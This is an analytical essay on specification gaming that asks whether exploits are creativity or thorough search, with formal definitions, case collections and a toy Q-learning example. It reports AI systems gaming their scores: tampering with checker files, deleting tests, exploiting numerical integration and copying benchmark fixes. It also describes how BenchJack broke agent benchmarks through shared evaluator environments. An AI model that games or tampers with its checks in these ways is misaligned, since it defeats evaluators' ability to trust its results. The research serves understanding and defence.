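# Specification gaming: creative problem solving or search for loopholes

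## What specification gaming is and what the dispute is about

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies its objective as written but misses the outcome its designers wanted. It arises because engineers have to write an objective in a form that a computer can score, and a program then searches for behaviour that scores well. Researchers have reported cases since at least the 1990s, in simulated creatures, robot arms, video games and, more recently, language models that write code. They disagree about whether the behaviour is inventive or is what any thorough search will find when the designers have left a gap in the objective.

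Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a much-cited case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training programs on racing games, including CoastRunners, in which players race boats around a course. Most people understand the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go together with finishing. The trained program instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

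Clark and Amodei report that the boat could score highly without finishing the course, and that circling earned more points than completing the course in the normal way can. They do not report how often the boat finished. The 20 percent figure compares only scores, so it does not show whether the boat ever finished.

### The terms

The specification is everything that tells a system what counts as success: the reward or score, the environment in which the system acts, and the procedure that checks the result. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020) uses the term in a similarly broad sense, and its examples show that any of these parts can be at fault. Designers who wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one chose the wrong reward, the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over. A simulated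 robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics happened to allow it. A robot hand meant to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the attempt.

A proxy is the measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what the designer wants. The height of a block's face is a proxy for a stacked block, and points are a proxy for winning a race. OpenAI put the reliance on proxies down to the difficulty of capturing exactly what people want an agent to do. Joar Skalse and co-workers made the idea precise in 2022. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their definition, a reward function is hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. In symbols, let π be a policy, that is, a rule for choosing actions. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that the policy can expect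 to collect, and T(π) the total it would collect if the reward measured what the designers really want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

P(π₂) > P(π₁) and T(π₂) < T(π₁).

For the boat, π₁ is racing to the finish and π₂ is circling in the lagoon. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding programs, credits Skalse's group with a proof that almost every proxy has such pairs. The proof concerns only which policies exist, while the dispute over creativity is about whether a particular learner will ever reach π₂ and what it needs to get there.

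Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the system exploits a reward signal or the mechanism that computes a score. The term is also used more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats it as a synonym for specification gaming and sorts cases by what needs fixing. Designers have to change what they reward if the reward is flawed, and fix the environment if it has a bug or lacks a rule that everyone took for granted. The boundary between these cases is fuzzy, as the paper notes, because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

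Another ambiguity matters more for language models. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its code. The two often occur together, but a model may cheat on prompted tasks even if no flawed reward ever reinforced cheating. The boat's behavior was purely the first kind, because nobody had described a race to it and it had no stated goal to disregard.

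In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming only if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. A boat that went in circles and hit nothing would score poorly, so it would just be a bad racer. This line is harder to draw with language models. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna says it is a judgment call whether some of their behaviour is specification gaming or a failure of capability.

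### How the systems arrive at such behaviour

An evolutionary algorithm works much like animal breeding. The programmer starts with a population of candidates, such as controllers for a legged robot, each stored as a list of numbers or instructions. A fitness function scores every candidate; for the robot, the score might be the distance walked before falling over. The algorithm copies the candidates that score best, makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes combines parts of two parents, and drops the rest. Then it scores the new generation and repeats, perhaps thousands of times. It has no information about the goal apart from the score.

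*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from 1994, when Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, and some of them somersaulted to travel a little further. To prevent this, the simulation had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

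Reinforcement learning usually trains a single learner, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. Early in training its choices are close to random. When some actions lead to more reward than usual, the training procedure adjusts the policy so that those actions become more likely in similar situations. What the procedure tries to increase is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

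G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The boat's only rewards were points from targets, so crossing the finishing line could matter only if it led to more points. OpenAI therefore suggested training the agent to imitate human players, which would have made it race because the vast majority of humans try to complete the course. It also suggested adding a very small amount of human feedback during training, which might have kept the boat from circling.

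Krakovna and colleagues explain the boat's behavior a little differently from OpenAI. They treat the target points as reward shaping, meaning extra rewards on the way to a goal that make the goal easier to learn, whereas OpenAI treats them as the game's way of keeping score. On either account, the points changed which policy was best. Shaping rewards can do this unless they are potential-based, meaning that each bonus equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. With potential-based rewards (leaving discounting aside), a boat that circles back to where it started earns no net bonus, because its gains and losses cancel.

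### Where the cases come from

Two collections supply many of the examples in this debate. For the first, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes on computers. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. That is an advantage over stories that had mostly circulated by word of mouth, but it also means that the researchers are vouching for their own surprise.

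Not all 32 cases are specification gaming. It makes up most of two of the paper's four groups, one on badly chosen fitness functions and the other on exploited bugs in software or hardware. The third group contains valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, such as a circuit that depended on physical quirks of its chip. The fourth contains digital results that resemble living nature, such as parasites among self-copying programs. Lehman and colleagues count all four groups as evidence of creativity, so their argument does not rest on exploits alone.

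DeepMind's list is narrower. Victoria Krakovna, who compiled it, checked whether each entry fit the definition of specification gaming or was merely surprising. In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples, drawn from older lists and other researchers' contributions. In the undated interview with AI Impacts, the figure is over 70. The two collections overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases twice. About a dozen entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a third-party copy of DeepMind's list, trace back to Lehman and colleagues, including Sims's falling creatures.

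A list of successful exploits cannot show how often they occur without a count of the runs that had none. Ninety submissions from an unknown number of experiments are consistent with exploits in half of all runs or in hardly any.

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of their anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution, but the anecdotes do not establish that. They also propose surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. This would be a better start, though the results would still depend on the researchers' expectations as well as on the algorithms. Researchers now have counts for language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran a range of models through eight settings in which an unintended action scores well, and every frontier model they tested took such actions at least some of the time in most of the settings. Because the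 researchers built these settings to make such actions possible, the rates do not carry over to ordinary use, and still less to the evolved creatures of the 1990s.

### Two perspectives and two readings

Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives from which the same exploit can be good or bad news. Someone who develops learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. When Atari games are used to test this, it does not matter whether the agent gets its score through a loophole the designers did not have in mind. An exploit is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to satisfy the specification. For someone who wants Lego blocks stacked, an exploit that leaves them unstacked is a failure. Krakovna and colleagues blame this failure on the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that better algorithms can make the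 problem worse, since a strong one may find an intricate unintended solution, while a weak one would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer meant.

They also put exploits and admired discoveries on one spectrum. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, is at the desirable end. It surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The flipped Lego block is at the other end. They attribute the difference to how correct the specification was, and they say there is no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. If they are right, anyone who calls Move 37 creative needs a reason not to call the flipped block creative too, and the block's bad outcome is not obviously one.

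The two perspectives concern whose purpose the behaviour serves, while the dispute over creativity concerns the process that produced it. An answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. For example, an engineer can welcome an exploit as proof of a strong optimiser and still think the process wasn't inventive.

The creativity reading is that exploits show inventive problem solving. Lehman and colleagues state this most openly, calling evolution "inherently creative" both on a computer and in nature. Part of their argument is that people call lawyers creative for finding subtle loopholes in the law, and evolutionary algorithms find similar loopholes in fitness functions. They argue that it would be parochial to deny evolution a label that human inventors would get for the same products. They take creativity to require only that a thing be original and effective, and they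 concede that evolution lacks the foresight and intention of human creators, so their claim is a fairly modest one about products. Krakovna and colleagues also refer to an agent's "ingenuity" and "creativity", but they don't argue for the words.

On the search reading, exploits show only that a system searched thoroughly through gaps its designers left open. Clark and Amodei come close to this reading in the OpenAI post, where they call the boat's behaviour a failure mode, explain it by the layout of the targets, and give the agent no credit for invention. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that machines "respond to the incentives presented to them", as humans and animals do. Its example is a captive dolphin in Mississippi that got fish for bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin hid trash in a corner of its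 habitat and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. This example may not help the search reading much, since many people would call the dolphin clever. Neither text denies outright that an exploit can be creative, but both explain the behaviour without appealing to creativity.

Some of the best support for the search reading comes from proponents of the creativity reading. Lehman and colleagues remark that it is often functionally simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole in the measure than to achieve the desired outcome. For example, falling over takes less coordination than walking. If exploits are often easier to find, a search with no insight should reach many of them first, so the designer's surprise is weak evidence of invention. This argument does not apply to cases where the exploit looks harder than the intended solution.

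The same passage can describe specification gaming both as ingenuity and as the use of loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people who used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs for mathematical problems. According to the study, the system's reward hacks can be "particularly ingenious", and one user reported that it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The same passage describes the effort it takes to close the loopholes and get the system to "search for the thing" the user wants. The study attributes the ingenuity to AlphaEvolve's use of a language model to write changes to the code, which a classic evolutionary algorithm makes at random. Sims's falling towers evolved without any component that had learned from human programs, so deciding whether they were creative does not settle whether the redefined list was.

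## What makes something a loophole

Whether a behaviour counts as a loophole depends on what the setup allowed, what the designers expected and what they wanted. A little set notation keeps these apart. Let B be the set of all behaviours that the real setup allows, and let M be the part of B that the designers had in mind when they wrote the specification. For a behaviour b, R(b) is the score it earns under the proxy and U(b) is its value to the designers. (R and U correspond to P and T in the earlier inequality.) Then:

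- b is a loophole if b is outside M, R(b) is high and U(b) is low;
- b is an innovation if b is outside M, R(b) is high and U(b) is high.

"High" can mean at least as high as the solution the designers expected. Strictly, the loophole is the possibility, and an exploit is a system's use of it.

A behaviour inside M can also have a high R and a low U. Krakovna and colleagues give copying homework as an example of a loophole. Most teachers know that students can copy, so under the definition used here, copying is a weakness the teacher has accepted rather than a loophole. M also has to be fixed at a particular date. If it grew whenever the designers learned something, a loophole would stop being one as soon as somebody reported it, even if nobody had fixed it.

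U is harder to specify, because designers have no opinion about most behaviours until they see them. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search that found a lens system that beat two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two. The system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Probably nobody had considered the value of such a lens before, but anyone in the field could judge it at a glance. So U(b) is best read as the verdict the designers would give if they saw b and its consequences.

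### Three kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a measure that misses the intent. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty computer programs. Its user writes a set of tests, GenProg changes the program's code, and versions that pass more tests leave more offspring. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. For an output y₁, …, yₙ, the tests required only that

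yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1,

and with no numbers in the list there is nothing to check. Sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. People who write tests for human programmers can usually leave that out. If the tests checked nothing but order, a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would have passed as well, so the empty list was one exploit among many that this loophole allowed. Another GenProg project capped processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever and used none.

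Sometimes the measure is fine but the designers' model of the environment is wrong. William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something new like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They had a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms and used its energy estimate as the fitness function. The algorithm placed all the atoms at a single point in space, an impossible arrangement that had very low energy under the model. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, and the team reran the search. The new result also had very low energy but violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

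Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment failed in a similar way. He was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft after it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero. An enormous force could therefore register as zero, in which case the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

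Feldt had surely thought of excessive braking force, since the task was to avoid it, but he had not foreseen the score it would get. The definition of M therefore needs correcting so that a behaviour belongs to M only if the designers had a roughly correct idea of what it does and how it would score.

We can tell a bad measure from a bad model by asking whether the same measure would give the right result on the real thing. Instruments on a real aircraft would have recorded a violent stop, and real carbon atoms cannot occupy the same point. The sorting tests, however, checked a real program's output and still passed an empty list.

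A program may also be able to alter the checker itself. In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function rewarded programs for producing output close to an ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly got perfect scores. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when the files were missing, so its peers got perfect scores too.

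To describe this case, R needs a second argument, the state s of the checker. A designer who writes R(b) assumes that s stays at its initial value s₀. Deleting the files changed the state to s₁, and R(b, s₁) was perfect for every b. The deletion raised the scores of other candidates that had done nothing new, whereas an empty list doesn't affect any other candidate's score. A researcher can check the records of a run for scores that rose without a change in the candidate's behavior.

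Krakovna and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for an agent's interference with its objective. They write that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its task specification, and that this assumption holds in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world. GenProg's candidates ran entirely on a computer, but it wasn't a sandbox in the relevant sense because they could access the answer files.

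### Hackable proxies

Each of these gaps looks easy to close once somebody has found it. It is tempting to conclude that a careful enough designer could write a proxy without any. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is almost never possible in a strict sense. As before, the pair R, U is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with R(π) < R(π′) and U(π) > U(π′); otherwise it is unhackable. A lot depends on the set Π of policies under consideration, as their example of a cleaning robot shows. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally, so U is the number of clean rooms. Suppose R rewards only the attic. Then R and U rank these two policies in opposite order:

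| Policy | R | U |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

If R instead rewards the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen. But R and the true reward never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so R is unhackable.

The second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, which gives R = 1 and U = 1. Another cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing, so its expected values are R = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and U = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This policy is worse than the attic policy under R but better under U, so allowing random behavior makes the pair hackable.

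The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Let Π contain every policy whose choices depend only on the current state, including policies that choose at random. If R and U are unhackable on Π, and neither gives all policies the same value, then for every π and π′

R(π) < R(π′) exactly when U(π) < U(π′).

A proxy that can never mislead must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy gives a learner nothing to learn from. The proof depends on linearity. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions usually counting for less. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest increase in the space of these frequencies. If the directions for R and U differ at all, some small change of policy raises R and lowers U.

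The theorem also applies when we consider only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the robot is limited to a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking everything as U does. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is one example.

The result is weaker than it may sound. Any reversal counts, however small, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also treats complex behaviours with a low R and a high U as a problem, even though some are very unlikely to arise. Their example is a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. In an earlier experiment they cite, Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimisation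 led to reward hacking in five.

The theorem also leaves out M. It guarantees that R and U diverge somewhere, but a loophole exists only if the designer did not see where. An owner who rewards only the attic can predict what will happen to the kitchen, so the pair is hackable but has no loophole. A designer can check every case in a task with three rooms, but cannot realistically do so for programs hundreds of lines long.

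### The Lego block and Move 37

Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of solutions from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, and see no objective way to tell them apart. That claim seems too strong for these two cases. Both were novel behaviours that scored well, so the difference has to be in U, which is easy to determine for both. Anyone can see whether the red block is on top of the blue one. Go is unusual in having a proxy that is hard to fault. The program's objective was to win, and its designers wanted it to win, so R and U rank its policies alike.

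Krakovna and colleagues give a fuller specification that would rule out the flipped block. It requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block's top face. But this is just a better R, and someone had to consult U to write it. Perhaps they mean by the claim only that the difference isn't in the score or the behaviour, so an observer has to know what the designers wanted. If so, the claim is right, but it is less alarming, because one can usually ask the designers.

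It has more force where people disagree about U. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One entry used a neural network that evolved to open with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Lehman and colleagues classify this as an exploited bug. That is the natural verdict if the tournament was meant to reward good play, but the move was a fair way to win if the tournament was meant to reward programs that could cope with any opponent. The objective was winning, as it was for AlphaGo, and studying the move more closely would not settle which verdict is right.

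So a solution's place on the spectrum depends on how closely R matches U, and sometimes on how settled U is, but not on how clever the solution is.

### Valid constructions and exploits from one system

If the difference lies in U, the same system should produce innovations when the checker is sound and exploits when the checker has gaps. Experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs and whose users called some of its hacks ingenious, come close to testing this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and did worse in the rest. Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system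 found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions.

AlphaEvolve runs the usual evolutionary loop, with a language model writing the changes. In most of these experiments, each evolved program searched for a mathematical object instead of writing one down directly. It had a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. The loop does not depend on the branch of mathematics, as *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains, so the mathematician must design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

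The closest example to a matched pair comes from a group of problems about how much two curves must overlap when one slides across the other. AlphaEvolve improved the published bounds on four of these problems, lowering the best known upper bound for one constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The candidates were step functions, which are curves made of flat pieces of fixed width. A computer can calculate the overlap of two such curves as a finite sum, which leaves little room for error.

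On a closely related fifth problem, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scoring code estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the system eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score. Such methods typically sample a curve at a limited number of points. Suppose the points are 0.01 apart, and a curve is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.0001 at one of them. A simple method treats the spike as 0.01 wide and overestimates its area a hundredfold. Like the aircraft simulator, the scoring code was a faulty model of something the researchers had defined correctly.

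The comparison is not controlled. The team attempted the fifth problem first, before they thought of evolving search routines, and they also forced the system to use a fixed set of their own transformations. They write that they would use step functions if they tried again. For a different problem, they built two checkers, a fast one that used rounded decimals and could be exploited, and a slower one that used exact fractions. Running the same search against both and counting the exploits would be a better-controlled experiment, but they report no such count.

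More recent work combines a fast score with a strict final check. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve modified an optimisation program to lower a bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. The researchers then rounded the final solution to fractions, recomputed every quantity exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction chosen to keep the bound valid. Rounding errors could still mislead the search, but they could not make the certified bound invalid.

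If one process produces both the improved bounds and the irregular functions, anyone who thinks creativity is a property of the process has to call both creative or neither. They can't admire the improved bounds but dismiss the irregular functions as mere search on the ground that they were worthless. The loop that generated the functions had access only to R, not to their worth. They also can't call the irregular functions ingenious and the improved bounds routine optimisation. To call only one of the two creative, they would have to judge creativity partly by the value of the product, and then say whether R or U measures that value.

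The loop is the same in every run, but the language model inside it may do different things, which would weaken this argument. On a classical inequality whose best function is known to be the bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve immediately or after one or two iterations, and Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the problem. The irregular functions may have come from many small changes that happened to raise the score, or from a model that had worked out the weakness of numerical integration. The paper does not trace how they arose, so it remains open whether "one process" describes what the model did as well as the loop.

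The valid results do not clearly support the creativity interpretation either. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a sophisticated search algorithm. They find that it excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, which people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so much work. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

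### Gaps in current benchmarks

The cases so far come from designers who happened to notice an exploit. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, searched systematically for loopholes in benchmarks for AI agents. In these benchmarks, a language model performs tasks such as repairing software or using websites, and a program scores the outcome. Buntz (2026) reported in April, in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that the team's exploit program solved no tasks but scored 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld.

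In May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the work to ten benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight types of flaws, and writes an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks without solving any tasks, but stayed below 90 percent on the tenth, AgentBench. It reported 219 distinct flaws in all.

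Most of the damage came from a few flaws that affected nearly every task. In eight of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw let the agent's work influence the scoring process, for example because the agent and the evaluator shared an environment or the evaluator trusted output that the agent could change. These flaws resemble GenProg's deleted files more than its empty list. The other two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench, left answers where the agent could reach them and also had weak scoring rules.

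Wang and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The figure also doesn't show how often agents use such gaps without being asked to look for them. The paper does cite one case from practice, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. Its claimed score on the software benchmark SWE-bench was 81.4 percent, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's history.

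Attempts to repair the benchmarks suggest that some loopholes were isolated flaws and others came from the benchmark's basic design. After a second coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original exploits almost never worked. But BenchJack then searched again, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, a new exploit usually bypassed the patch, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from near 100 percent to under 10 percent, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

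Zero here means that BenchJack found nothing more, and the results on OSWorld are a reason to treat that with caution. The exploit program reached 73 percent on OSWorld in April, and BenchJack reached more than 90 percent a few weeks later. If both teams measured the same version in the same way, the April figure understated the gap because the search had stopped too early.

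## What search can find without understanding

Searching means generating candidates, scoring them and using a rule to choose what to try next. A candidate can be a creature's body, a list of numbers or a way of driving a boat. A person trying every key on a ring is searching, and so is a chess program that looks ten moves ahead. These searches differ in the information that guides the next choice, so "only search" means something different for each.

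### From blind sampling to planning

Blind sampling uses no information at all. The program draws candidates at random, and a failure has no influence on later draws. Suppose a share p of all candidates succeeds, and let E be the expected number of trials. The program always needs one trial, and with probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it began, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

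If one candidate in a thousand works, a random search takes a thousand trials on average, which a computer can run quickly. Software testers search this way when they "fuzz" a program, feeding it random inputs until it crashes. But the chance of success shrinks very quickly when many things have to be right at once. If a machine works only when 100 on-off switches are all in the correct position, the chance that a random setting works is 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the search takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ trials on average. At a billion trials a second, that would take around 40 trillion years.

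Now suppose the machine displays how many switches are correct. A program can start from any setting, flip the first switch, keep the change if the number goes up, undo it otherwise, and move on to the next switch. It finishes after at most 101 trials. A cruder program, which picks switches at random and keeps no record of which it has tried, needs about 450 trials if half of the switches are correct at the start. Neither program has information about what the switches do. The whole saving comes from the graded score, which the machine's designer supplied.

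This method is called hill climbing, and evolutionary algorithms do it with a whole population. Their changes are random, which is what "blind" means in theories of creativity as blind variation, but selection by score guides the search. Sims's runs typically had populations of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation, and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so each run produced only about 12,000 to 24,000 creatures. Sampling that many creatures at random would have little chance of finding anything rarer than one in 100,000.

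A simple hill climber gets stuck when every small change lowers the score. Populations can sometimes get past such points. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Lenski's group in which self-copying programs could evolve the ability to tell whether two numbers were equal. About half of the populations succeeded, and some of the successful lines went through mutations that lowered their fitness, including two that halved it.

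How finely a score is graded matters in current systems too. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the problem of arranging cylinders so that they touch. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders, rather than by the more obvious count of contacts, made the search faster and more successful because near misses earned credit. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* warns that without a smooth score, this kind of program search tends either to stagnate or to exploit loopholes in the evaluator. Both outcomes make sense if only a full solution earns credit, because a loophole may then be the only way to raise the score. But partial credit can also be exploited, as it was in DeepMind's account of the boat race, where the target points served as partial credit.

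Reinforcement learning uses experience to guide the search, so later attempts tend to be better than the first ones. A language model has already learned patterns from human text and code before it attempts the task. AlphaEvolve combines such a model with a score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry and still describes the system as a search engine over Python scripts.

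A planner uses a model of the world to predict what an option would lead to before trying it. For example, a chess program can reject a blunder without playing it. A planner could also find an exploit that had never earned it any reward, provided its model contained the loophole.

### A toy track

An invented example shows how little a learner needs to end up circling like the boat in CoastRunners. A boat starts at a fork. If it goes right, it crosses the finishing line on its third move, gets 10 points, and the race ends. If it goes left, it loops back to the fork in three moves and hits a target worth 1 point on the third. The target reappears before the boat comes round again.

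With the discounted sum of rewards used earlier, a reward on the third move counts γ² times its face value. The returns are

finishing at once: 10γ²

circling for ever: γ² + γ⁵ + γ⁸ + … = γ²/(1 − γ³).

Circling wins when 1/(1 − γ³) is greater than 10. That means γ³ must exceed 0.9, so γ must exceed about 0.965.

| γ | Finishing at once | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.10 | 2.99 |
| 0.95 | 9.03 | 6.33 |
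| 0.99 | 9.80 | 33.00 |

These figures show which behaviour is best, but not how a learner gets there. Suppose the learner stores two numbers, an estimate F for going right and an estimate C for going left, both zero at first. After each trip it replaces the estimate for the branch it took. The new value is the discounted reward from the trip plus, if the boat is back at the fork, γ³ times the larger of the two current estimates. This is a simplified form of a standard method called Q-learning. The learner usually takes the branch with the higher estimate, but occasionally it takes the other one at random. With γ = 0.99, a run might go as follows:

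1. The boat happens to go left. Both estimates are still zero, so C becomes 0.98.
2. At the fork it happens to go right and finishes. F becomes 9.80.
3. In the next race F is higher, but a random choice sends the boat left. C becomes 0.98 + 0.97 × 9.80, or 10.49.
4. C is now higher than F, so the boat goes left again, and C becomes 11.16.

From there C rises to 11.81 and keeps climbing towards 33, and the boat finishes only when a random choice sends it right. At the decisive third step, a lap earns 0.98 but delays the 10-point bonus, which reduces the bonus's value by about 0.29. Another lap before finishing is therefore worthwhile, and the same calculation holds after every lap.

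The learner consists of two numbers and a rule for changing them, and none of this represents a race, an opponent or a finishing line. With γ = 0.90, the third step would give C a value of only 6.71, against 8.10 for F, so the boat would keep finishing the race. The learner would still have no representation of racing, although somebody who watched only that version might conclude that the boat had learned what racing is about.

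A learner can also circle because it has not searched enough. If it never went right, F would stay at zero and the boat would circle even at γ = 0.90, where finishing is worth more. But the real boat earned more by circling, which suggests that the incentive caused the behavior rather than too little exploration.

As with the toy learner, training much larger systems does not distinguish exploits from real solutions. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes this point about programs that learn to repair software. Their reward comes from hidden tests, so training reinforces any behaviour that passes them, just as it would a real repair. Known exploits include deleting tests and exiting early with a success status. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends recording real task measures separately from the training reward. On the toy track, the number of finished races would fall to almost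 zero while the return rose.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this process in language models. They trained two small models on programming exercises that contained a loophole, in 325 separate runs, and recorded when at least half of the attempts at a training step were exploits. In their account, training amplifies an exploit once the model has happened to produce it. It also took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each exercise, as one would expect if the first step is a matter of luck. If an exploit turns up in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one is 15 percent with 16 attempts and 47 percent with 64. (The 1 percent is an illustration, but 16 and 64 were the limits of the range that they tried.)

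Some models that exploited the loophole more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. The timing also depended on the order of the exercises, and it varied between repeated runs of the same set-up.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that contains no code and no language model. For each exercise, it tracks only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else, and updates them based on the outcomes in each batch. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the typical takeover time for the larger model in eight new set-ups. Its predictions were off by 11 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for estimates from five actual runs of each set-up. This is good evidence that the spread of an exploit depends mainly on sampling and reinforcement, since the simulator predicted it quite well without including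 anything the model may understand about the loophole.

### Why the loophole often comes first

A search tends to reach whichever outcome it is more likely to hit by chance, or whichever one the score rises towards more steadily. Suppose the route to the finish on the toy track had ten forks and the loop had two, with two possible turns at each fork and only one of them correct. A boat that steered at random would, on average, finish once in 1,024 attempts and complete the loop once in four, so it would typically circle hundreds of times before it first finished.

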